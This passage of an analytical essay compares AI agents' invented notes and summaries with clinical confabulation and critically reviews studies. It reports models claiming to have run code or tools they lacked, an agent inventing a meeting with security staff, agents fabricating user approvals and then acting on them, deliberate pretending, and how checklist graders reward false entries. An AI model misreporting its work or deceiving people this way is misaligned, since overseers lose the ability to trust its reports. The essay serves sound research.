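Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, come closest to counting how often summaries contain material with no basis in the agent's history. They examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote while carrying out 90 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, payments and similar uses. The summaries followed the format of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. A second model checked whether each of the summaries' 26,881 entries contained information from the apps' output or the previous summary.

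It found no such source for 17.9% of the entries. The share varied greatly with the section of the summary.

| Section | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers (names, dates, file paths) | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These figures are not rates of invention, because entries without a source were correct almost as often as entries with one (90.6% versus 92.2%). The user's instruction did not count as a source, although OpenClaw automatically puts it first in the list of pending requests. With 667 summaries, about half of the 1,384 pending requests must be copies of that instruction. Open tasks can also lack a source because they are plans, which apps are not expected to report.

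Of 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected from various agent systems, 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. A summary written to these instructions is partly a report of the past and partly new reasoning, with both in the same format. In the OpenClaw summaries, the sections closest to a plain report had the fewest entries without a source.

Some of the new reasoning was harmful. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a particular entry in a summary. Previous output supported only four of these entries and contradicted three. In one run, the user asked for a copy of a habit log, adding "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit with a yes or no, so the agent should have changed the answer for meditation to no. The summary recorded the remark as a decision to leave out meditation, and the agent deleted the line. In another run, the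 user asked only for a refund, but the summary added the task of verifying and reporting the transaction. The agent then submitted a transaction number as its answer when the task called for none.

These results are less general than they look. Nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single scenario, and language models did the tracing. The researchers also forced compaction at about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), far earlier than most agents need it. Most of the harmful entries were misread instructions or made-up duties, which resemble the unrealistic plans of the 53-year-old woman in Bern more than a false memory of the previous day. The few false statements about past events were mistakes in real information, such as a wrong total for payments to a roommate.

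*Slipstream* describes a somewhat clearer case of invention. An agent following a trail of clues had confirmed the name Tom Thumb, but the summary replaced it with a made-up one, and the agent searched for the wrong thing from then on. This is a false finding, though, and an invented event would be closer to what patients report.

### The shopkeeper's meeting

The best-known invented event in an agent's notes comes from Project Vend. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, talked to customers on Slack and kept notes.

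On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, though nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

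Claudius's notes from 1 April describe a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, someone at the meeting told Claudius that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

Like a confabulation, the entry was a false account of the agent's own past that sounded reasonable in context, and Claudius repeated it to other people. It also resembles a secondary confabulation, since it reconciled Claudius's claim to be human with the staff's objections. But Henry kept his claim about a four-month marriage by saying his children were adopted, whereas the invented meeting let Claudius give up its claim.

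It is harder to say whether Claudius was sincere, since a human shopkeeper who had embarrassed himself might invent such a meeting as an excuse. Anthropic does not claim to know, and writes that it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the setup had misled the agent, which believed it was using email when it was using Slack. This was a single episode with a now-old model, and Anthropic changed the setup for the project's second phase. The episode shows that an agent can write an invented event into its notes, but not how often that happens.

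### Reports from 2026

More recent cases come mainly from people who use programming agents. The researcher Edward James Young reported that Claude Code sometimes invented user messages while it was working alone, checking on training runs at intervals. Between checks, it would write a message labelled as coming from a human and then act on it. Young and a colleague saw this with two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

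Another user described a similar case in the same discussion. Claude Code had asked whether it should commit his changes (save them to the project's history) and update a file of instructions. The next message contained the words "Yes, please commit" and approval for the update. The user stopped the agent and said he had not typed that. The agent replied that the message had appeared to come from him and that it would disregard it.

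An invented message of this kind can become a note without any further mistake. If the software had compacted the history before the user stepped in, an accurate summary of that history would have recorded that he approved the change. Checking the summary against the history would not have caught the error. That would have required a record that kept the user's typing separate from the model's text.

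In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, the blogger therealjhuber describes a false entry in a handover document. Claude had already reported a security incident that never occurred, and therealjhuber had made a decision because of it. He then asked Claude to write a handover document for a new session and specified that it must contain no hallucinations. Claude wrote that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers, when it had returned an empty list. Claude noticed the error when it reread the document, so the false entry did not reach the next session.

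The blogger Crosley describes an agent that made up a method of calculation, wrote the inflated figures to its memory file, and published them on eight platforms in the next session before anyone caught the error. This case involved a false finding rather than an invented event.

Empty or cancelled results appear repeatedly in these reports. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, an independent page (yurukusa, 2026), lists complaints that the model reported output from commands that had never run or had been cancelled. In one of them, it also made up an instruction from the user. These cases resemble the clinical gap-filling account more than the others do, because the model fills an identifiable gap.

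Developers have directly measured how often models invent results, though not in notes. Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that required tools they didn't have, such as a database or a command line, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview avoided making up a result in 84.8% of cases, compared with 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6, but it still invented something on about one prompt in seven. Earlier models often wrote out both the command and its supposed output. Each prompt was a separate test, so the figures don't show how often an agent with working tools would invent a result during a week-long job.

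Apart from these measurements, the evidence in this group is anecdotal. Most of it concerns a single product, and it comes from people annoyed enough to write about what happened. They rarely publish the complete execution record, so an outsider often can't confirm that the event did not occur.

### Whether the inventions are routine

Patients' confabulations mostly describe ordinary life, and often the patient mistakes a habit for a single event. Many of the agents' inventions are ordinary too. Shopkeepers talk to suppliers about restocking, users approve changes, and companies hold meetings after someone has contacted security. Each follows a script, as MG's story did. Claudius may also have based its invented meeting partly on something real, since it had just been writing to the security staff.

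Other invented events are impossible, such as signing a contract at the Simpsons' house or an AI shopkeeper with no body owning a blazer. These claims are closer to fantastic confabulation, which is rare in patients. It may be more common in agents, but we can't tell from the published cases, because people are more likely to notice and share a strange story. A routine false entry, such as a backup test that nobody ran, would probably go unnoticed unless someone checked the execution record.

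Even with a complete collection of invented entries, researchers would have to compare them with true entries from the same jobs to show that the invented ones depend more on scripts. Dalla Barba and colleagues could compare their patients' confabulations because they had asked every patient the same questions, but an agent that spends its week copying files and running tests will write mainly about those tasks, whether or not the entries are true.

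The evidence for habits is weaker still. The closest parallel would be an agent that has run the same check after every change for days, skips it once, and records it as done. Young's agents could have made this mistake, since they were checking training runs repeatedly. But the reported inventions were messages from a user, some containing instructions to change how the agent did the checks.

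## Why a language model asserts an event instead of reporting a gap

Language models can report gaps in their knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. But when given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, outside the format of a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball".

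The guess reflects pretraining, when a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. A sentence that begins this way nearly always ends with a sport. Developers then fine-tune the model to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline questions it cannot answer. Models still invent answers, and researchers have looked for the reasons in what happens inside them before they answer and in what their training rewards.

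### How a familiar name suppresses a refusal

At each word, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can break this state down into features, which are patterns that become active for a recognisable kind of input. They can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is running and see whether the answer changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael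 Joordan".

These features also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smallest model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

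Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Haiku. Its "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". Michael Batkin's name doesn't do this, so the model outputs a refusal. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model output a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

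The same study includes an error that the researchers did not induce. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Several known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them far enough, the model declined to name a paper. Recognising his name had apparently led the model to answer even though it lacked the information to do so correctly.

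This is a plausible account of one error, but the evidence has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect. Strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, even though the account might lead one to expect a refusal. They accept that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Familiar is not the same as true

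The Karpathy error suggests that the signal registers whether the model knows the name, not whether it knows the answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found the same limit in a family of Polish models. An internal measure could show that a model had never encountered the made-up athlete "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether it was about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also concludes that internal states mostly reveal whether a model is recalling something it learned, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is true.

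A model can also answer a question about a name that its internal states mark as unfamiliar. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on Polish people and cities, some of them invented. In all four model families, the internal states distinguished real names from invented ones, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, spontaneously refused to answer. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure entities, and even for the most popular tenth of real entities, only 16% of its answers were correct.

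Brzezinka raised Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate for well-known entities from 24% to 100% by shifting the model's internal state in one direction, and cut the rate for unknown entities from 73% to zero by shifting it the other way. The signal can therefore drive refusals in a model that has learned to refuse, but it has little visible effect in one that has not.

### How the signals compare with those in patients

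The known-entity features resemble the feeling of rightness in that both let an answer through, and an error occurs when either appears where it shouldn't. But a person has the feeling of rightness about a memory that has already come to mind, whereas Haiku's features respond to Karpathy's name before the model has produced any title. This makes the features closer to what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, the sense that one can answer a question before one has found the answer. A person can have a strong feeling of knowing and then come up with the wrong name.

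Reality filtering and Haiku's refusal mechanism have opposite defaults. In Schnider's account, the brain treats a memory as current unless a signal marks it as irrelevant, so patients who lose that signal take irrelevant memories as current. Haiku's "can't answer" features stay active unless a known-entity signal suppresses them, so losing that signal should make the model refuse questions it could answer.

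However, not every model refuses by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. It answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model seems to have refused because a question looked too recent, not because it lacked the fact. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony.

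Kazei then shifted the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Pushing it in one direction made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these continued as real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the opening words of a refusal worked equally well. Pushing it in the other direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. Kazei found no feature specific to confabulation, and suggests that this model confabulates by default when a fact is missing.

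| Process | What happens without the signal | What the signal does | How a false claim gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality filtering | The memory seems current | Marks the memory as irrelevant | The signal is missing |
| Feeling of rightness | The search continues | Makes the memory seem correct | The signal appears for a wrong memory |
| Known-entity features in Haiku | The model refuses | Allows an answer | The signal appears, but the model lacks the fact |
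| Refusal signal in Qwen3-1.7B | The model answers | Starts a refusal | The signal is missing or too weak |

Qwen3-1.7B is therefore closer to Schnider's patients than Haiku is, but only in that it goes ahead unless something stops it. The refusal signal has nothing to do with whether a memory belongs to the present. The signal that fails in the patients is part of a healthy brain, whereas a model acquires its default in training and the next version may have a different one. Kazei's results also come from very small models, and an agent that works for days would normally use a much larger one.

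### Memory for the agent's own actions

These experiments tested models on their knowledge of athletes, songs and prizes, which a model learns about in training. None tested whether a model remembers what it has done. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the awareness they found may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

If the mechanism did extend to an agent's past, it could explain the backup entry rather well. Language models are very familiar with backups, restores and matching files, and that familiarity might suppress a refusal even though the test never took place, just as familiarity with Karpathy's name suppressed one. The agent should then be more likely to invent a common procedure than an unusual one. But this pattern would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because common procedures also have well-known scripts and an agent is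 more likely to have carried them out.

The closest experiments concern a model's memory for its own words. Developers can write the beginning of a model's answer for it, which researchers call a prefill. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered a question and then reported whether its answer had been prefilled. It could do this because the internal states it had stored while reading the question carried information about what it was going to say. When the researchers replaced these states with ones that did not fit the answer, the model reported a prefill that had not occurred. It was also less likely to detect a real prefill when the replacement states fit that prefill.

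*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar method with Claude models. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident. The researchers then added an internal representation of that word to the model's earlier states, to see whether the model would accept the word as its own.

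These studies suggest that some models have a form of source monitoring: they can compare what they wrote with traces of what they were about to write, though false traces can mislead them. An agent that rereads its notes after compaction can no longer make this comparison, because the internal states that accompanied the old text are gone. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the agent could recognise the sentence about the backup test as its own invention.

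### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining already makes some invention likely. It compares writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. As a judge, the model accepts any statement to which it gives a high enough probability, and it is tested on an equal mix of valid statements and errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, assuming that there are many more ways to be wrong than right and that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

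Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An agent's own history is a more extreme case, because what it did on Monday does not appear in its training text at all. If the context window doesn't contain it either, the model can only guess what happened.

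This explains why a model might have a wrong answer available, but not why it gives that answer when it could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then on average

score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

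while the score for "I don't know" is always zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever there is any chance of being right, even one in a hundred. A model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

A penalty for errors changes this. If each error costs k points, then

score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × k

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, an answer given with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Answering and abstaining have the same expected score at 75%.

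Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test's instructions and penalizing wrong answers by t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (they give 2, which must be a slip). Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and passes only if its changes pass a set of tests. The tenth test, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing an invention.

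The argument has since appeared in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of a model's behaviour it explains, because a table of public tests does not show what a company rewarded during training. Companies also train their models to decline some questions, as Haiku did with Michael Batkin. The incentive applies to every question a model can't answer, so it doesn't explain why the model invents a paper by Karpathy but not one by Batson. The known-entity features could explain that difference.

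An agent's incentive to guess in its notes depends largely on what the scoring covers. Suppose the agent tests backups in most of its projects, but the relevant part of its history has disappeared from the context window. It might reasonably estimate a 60% chance that it tested this one. If a grader gives a point for a completed checklist and nothing for a blank, the agent scores better on average by writing that it did. If the grader reads only the checklist and not the execution record, even a deliberately false entry earns the point. A search tool does not remove the incentive because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that has searched without success still scores better by guessing.

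The incentive resembles the old explanation that patients confabulate out of embarrassment, since both assume that leaving a blank is worse than filling it. Both also fail to explain why the woman in Bern packed her suitcase, since she wasn't rewarded for doing so.

### Claims about work that the model never did

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it frequently claimed to have run some. It once said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with elaborate justifications.

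Transluce offered several possible explanations. Training that rewards correct answers may not reward a model for saying that it cannot do something. A model that had a code tool for much of its training may also act as though it still has one. The software also removed the model's private reasoning from the conversation before the user's next message, which may have contributed. If the user then asked how o3 had arrived at a number, the model no longer had access to that reasoning, and had to say so or make something up.

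Without its earlier reasoning, o3 would be in much the same position as a patient with amnesia whom a doctor asks about yesterday. The missing reasoning would not explain a false claim in the answer that the reasoning was for, because the reasoning was still available to the model. Transluce did not establish which of its hypotheses was right, and o3 is now an old model. Anthropic's tests of Claude models with missing tools showed that the problem has become less common but has not disappeared.

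Lindsey and colleagues recorded a similar claim in Haiku while examining the model's internal activity. They asked for the cosine of 23423, which Haiku cannot work out directly. It said it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found signs of a guess but not of a real calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one. In a variant where the user mentioned having worked out an answer by hand, Haiku worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate result that would lead to it, but presented its steps as an ordinary calculation.

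Lost history cannot explain the model's false report about the calculator, because the model was describing something it was supposedly doing at that moment. At least some false reports of work therefore need an explanation other than amnesia.

In some cases the explanation may be deliberate deception. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written, which it could not do. They argue that on certain difficult requests like this, the model's written reasoning frequently shows that it knew it had not done the work and decided to pretend. Such an admission is fairly strong evidence of deception, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of innocence, because Haiku's steps for the cosine problem also looked honest.

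### A lie, a guess or a confabulation

A lie requires the speaker to believe that what it says is false. Both Anthropic and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) apply this standard to language models, so a researcher has to find out what a model believes before calling its statement a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* therefore separates honesty from accuracy. It found that larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest, and that many leading models lied when pressured to. If false notes are mostly lies, more capable models will not necessarily write fewer of them.

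Someone can guess without believing that the answer is false, since he may think it is probably true or not care whether it is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech without regard for the truth "bullshit", and Lindsey and colleagues use his term for Haiku's claim that it had used a calculator.

The best-known philosophical definition of confabulation comes from William Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction* (2005). According to Hirstein, a person confabulates if she claims something and confidently believes it, although the thought is ill-grounded and she should know this but doesn't. The definition does not mention memory, so it also covers a patient who insists that her paralysed arm can move. It does not require the claim to be false either.

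The woman with the suitcase easily meets most of these conditions. The condition that she should have known better sounds odd, but Hirstein means that she would have known if her brain had been working properly, not that she was to blame. Lisa Bortolotti and Rochelle Cox, in *"Faultless" Ignorance* (2009), object that definitions of this type don't give sufficient conditions for confabulation, and that they focus on its faults when it may also help a patient preserve a sense of self. The first objection matters more here, because if the definition also fits people who aren't confabulating, an agent could fit it without having the patients' disorder.

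The backup entry clearly meets two of Hirstein's conditions, since the agent made a claim and the claim was ill-grounded. "Should know" is harder to apply because there is no healthy version of the agent to compare it with. A reasonable substitute test is whether the agent could have opened the execution record. If it could, it should have known. If it had no access to the record and nothing relevant in its context window, the most it should have known was that it had no evidence.

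The wording of the entry is a poor guide to the remaining features, which are belief, confidence and ignorance of the error. The probabilities that the model gave to its words are also a poor measure of its confidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can produce complete nonsense with high confidence, and that a trained "I don't know" looks just as confident as a correct fact. Kazei found the same in Qwen3-1.7B, which gave each word or part of a word an average probability of about 95% in its five most confident wrong answers.

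Changing the agent's circumstances would help distinguish a lie, a guess and a confabulation. If the entry is a lie, the truth should be available to the model somewhere, for instance in its reasoning or in its answer to a neutral question when nothing depends on the result. If it is a guess, the details should vary between repeated attempts. A DeepSeek model asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Guesses should also become less common when errors lose points and "no record" does not. A confabulation in Hirstein's sense should persist under that scoring, because the agent would treat the event as fact and see no risk in reporting it.

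These tests can give the wrong answer. A model may have learned to prefer one particular wrong date, so its guesses agree with one another. A confabulating patient may also change his story, as some of Dalla Barba's patients did between tests. The different kinds of evidence would have to support the same conclusion.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report, when asked, whether it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account of that work, gives results for a version of GPT-5 across five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and reported it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without reporting it in 2.9%, so it reported about 93% of its hallucinations.

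If a model can identify its invention as soon as someone asks, it doesn't meet Hirstein's condition of not knowing, or meets it only briefly. The high rate of admission suggests that most of these errors were closer to guesses or lies than to confabulations. But in 11% of cases, about a fifth of those without a hallucination, the model confessed to one anyway. Some of the correct confessions may therefore reflect a general readiness to confess, or a second look at an answer the model had accepted while writing it. According to the account, models also will not confess to something they don't know is wrong, so any true confabulations would be among the 2.9%.

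The tests concerned answers that the model had just given, but an agent may read a note that it wrote in an earlier session. On the fourth day the agent may have guessed that it tested the backup, or even known that it hadn't. On the sixth day it has only the sentence, which doesn't show that it was a guess or a lie. If someone now asks whether the backup is in order, the agent can say yes without guessing or lying.

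## Why a false entry survives contrary evidence

A false note about a backup can last for months, because nothing tests it until somebody needs the backup. Other false notes make the agent fail almost at once, which gives it a chance to drop them. Researchers can see whether agents do so by using Reflexion, a method in which an agent attempts the same task repeatedly and writes down why it failed.

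*Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) describes an agent that retries tasks it has failed. After a failed attempt, a language model receives the log of that attempt and writes a reflection, a short note that explains what went wrong and gives a new plan. The software then resets the task and adds the reflection to the agent's context window for the next attempt. The model itself does not change, so the agent can learn from its failures only through these notes, and it sees at most the last three.

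Shinn and colleagues tested the method mainly on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to desk 1". If a command has no effect, the game replies "Nothing happens." In one chore, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp was, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1, and its next attempt succeeded. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 chores within 12 attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the reflections were unhelpful, and the success rate rose only from 33% to 35%.

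The method relies on the agent to work out why it failed. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined cases in which the agent apparently could not. They use "memory confabulation" to mean false beliefs that an agent writes into its notes and keeps acting on despite contrary evidence about the task. ALFWorld provides plenty of this evidence, because the game repeats the task at the start of every attempt and the agent keeps failing.

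### Counting repeated reflections

Dixit and colleagues analysed public logs of a Reflexion agent that had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 chores. They give the model as gpt-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. In 50 of the chores, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. To measure how often it repeated itself, they defined a Reflection Repetition Rate:

Rate = near-copies of an earlier reflection ÷ all reflections after the first

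A reflection counts as a near-copy if it scores at least 0.85 for similarity to any earlier reflection on the same chore, where 1 means identical text. If an agent fails five times and writes five reflections, the rate is calculated over the last four, because the first has nothing to repeat. If three of those four are near-copies, the rate is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

Dixit and colleagues call a chore "frozen" if its repetition rate is 0.5 or more, and 16 of the 50 chores were. The agent needed an average of 7.6 trials to complete a frozen chore and 1.5 to complete the others. The correlation between repetition rate and number of trials was 0.81.

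The measure itself produces part of this correlation. An average of 1.5 reflections means that about half or more of the other 34 chores produced only one. With a single reflection, the agent has had no chance to repeat itself, and the formula divides by zero. Only chores that the agent fails several times can count as frozen, so frozen chores will necessarily appear more difficult.

Repetition also doesn't show that a reflection is false, because a correct explanation would be repeated too if the same obstacle stopped the agent every time. The model may simply be copying. An independent review of the program's code, also titled *Reflexion*, notes that the model is given its last three plans when it writes the next one. A language model given three similar texts is quite likely to produce a fourth. Copying could still preserve a mistake. Older reflections drop out of view, so a false idea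 can last for 14 attempts only if the model keeps writing it again.

### The mug and the tomato

Dixit and colleagues counted a repeated reflection as confabulated if it did not mention the object that the agent was supposed to handle. None of the 121 reflections on the 16 frozen chores mentioned the right object.

In the most striking case, the agent's chore in the game was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other chores, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object. In a chore with a desk lamp, the agent followed a search route that, according to Dixit and colleagues, belonged to the layout of a different home.

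An agent's failure to mention an object in its reflection is weak evidence that it holds a false belief. An agent that writes "I kept repeating the same command and should try another" may be right even though it doesn't mention the mug. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can name the right object and still be wrong, but they treat a missing object as sufficient evidence of confabulation. The reflection that named a tomato is much better evidence, because the tomato had no part in the task.

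The wrong details could have come from examples in the prompt. Reflexion shows the model two sample reflections, one about a bowl and a desk lamp. The successful reflection about the mug and the lamp follows this sample almost word for word, including the statement that the lamp was on desk 1, which was true in both homes. In a home where the lamp was elsewhere, the same copying would send the agent to the wrong place, and the mistake would look like a memory of another home.

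The sample reflections don't explain the tomato, since the other sample is about a mug. Reflexion also borrows examples of successful play from an earlier project. In one file of examples that Yao (2023) published in *ReAct Prompting*, the two cooling tasks involve a pan and a mug. But Yao's program loads its examples from another file, so the tomato may still have come from the prompt.

A labelling error is also possible. "Put a cool tomato in microwave" is a real ALFWorld task, which *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) uses as an example. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of the folder that held each chore's file. If the folder and log numbers did not match, the 14 reflections might accurately describe a chore with a tomato.

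Mismatched labels would explain why none of the 121 reflections named the right object. They would also explain how the agent eventually succeeded. According to the individual results in *Honest Lying*, it completed all 16 frozen chores after 2 to 14 failures, which is hard to understand if it had the wrong object in mind throughout. But mismatched labels would produce the right destination only by coincidence, and Dixit and colleagues report three chores with the right destination and the wrong object. Comparing the reflections with the task statements in the original logs would settle the question.

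### Removing the notes

The agent may have repeated itself on these chores because they were difficult. To check, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 chores again with gpt-3.5-turbo and wiped the notes before every attempt. The agent solved two chores, both involving a desk lamp, in one attempt each, compared with seven and eight attempts when it had notes. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the notes did harm in the two lamp chores and that the rest were beyond the model's ability.

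This is the right kind of experiment, but its comparison is unreliable. The results without notes come from new runs, and those with notes come from the old logs. Dixit and colleagues report no new run of ordinary Reflexion with gpt-3.5-turbo. The early version of *Reflexion* lists GPT-3 as the model for ALFWorld, so it is uncertain which model produced the old logs. The two lamp chores might have gone better because the model or the software had changed.

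The meaning of "one trial" also matters. If the agent succeeded on its first attempt, removing the notes cannot be the reason, because no agent has notes on its first attempt. If Dixit and colleagues count trials from zero, as they do for programming problems, the agent failed once and then succeeded without a reflection. That would be better evidence against the notes, though still from only two chores.

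The 14 failures are also hard to interpret. Thirteen were chores that required putting an object somewhere. No agent completed any of these in the new runs, yet the old logs apparently show an agent completing all 13. The wording of commands could explain this. In Yao's examples of successful play, the agent types "put" followed by the object, "in/on" and the destination. In the sample failure that Dixit and colleagues print, the agent types "in" instead of "in/on", and the game replies "Nothing happens." If the game rejected the wording, the agent would have failed however good its notes were.

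The totals in the paper don't resolve the matter. The summary lists none of the 16 chores as solved, either in the original logs or within ten trials, but the individual entries show 12 solved within ten trials.

### Supplying the failures

Dixit and colleagues also tried to make the reflections more accurate. In one version, the model had to quote the command that failed, give the cause in a sentence and then write a plan that named exact objects. With these reflections, the agent solved the same two lamp chores it had solved without notes.

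In the other version, a program searched the log for commands that had produced "Nothing happens" or that the agent had repeated. It put these failures and the task into the prompt and told the model not to invent its own interpretation.

| Version | Model | Chores solved (of 16) | Reflections naming the object | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Reflexion, old logs | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0 in the summary, 16 in the individual entries | 0% | 0.64 |
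| No notes | gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | No reflections | No reflections |
| Quoted failure | gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Failures extracted by software | gpt-3.5-turbo | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary Reflexion, new run | gpt-4o-mini | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

The rise from 0% to 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the new prompt repeats the task just before the model writes its reflection and asks for exact object names, so the model can mention the mug by copying it. The paper's count of 156 reflections is also doubtful, because thirteen unsolved chores with ten attempts each, plus the three solved ones, should give at most 137.

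The fall in the repetition rate from 0.64 to 0.10 suggests that the agent changed its plans. The one additional success was another lamp chore, which the agent solved in four trials after failing it both without notes and with quoted failures. One more success in 16 chores could easily be chance.

Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that tells an agent only that it has failed. The agent then doesn't know which step was wrong, but the model writes a plausible explanation anyway. They support this with logs from other tasks. The share of frozen cases was 82% in WebShop, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, but 17% (4 of 23) in HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which tests report the exact case that failed.

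Vague feedback probably does encourage false explanations, but these figures only weakly support that. Shopping and programming differ in many other ways. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, "frozen" instead meant that the agent never found the right answer in seven attempts. Dixit and colleagues also report that the agent corrected 5.9% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA, and they compare this with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop. But those two figures measure how often the agent repeated itself, which is nearly the opposite of how often it corrected itself.

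The programming results also count against the explanation. On one problem, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times, although the test output showed which case had failed. When Dixit and colleagues used software to extract the failed case and add it to the prompt, the average repetition rate on the four frozen problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44. But in this run the agent solved two of the four at the first attempt, and these counted as zero because they produced no reflections. On the two problems where it wrote reflections, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The agent solved two of the four problems both before and after the change.

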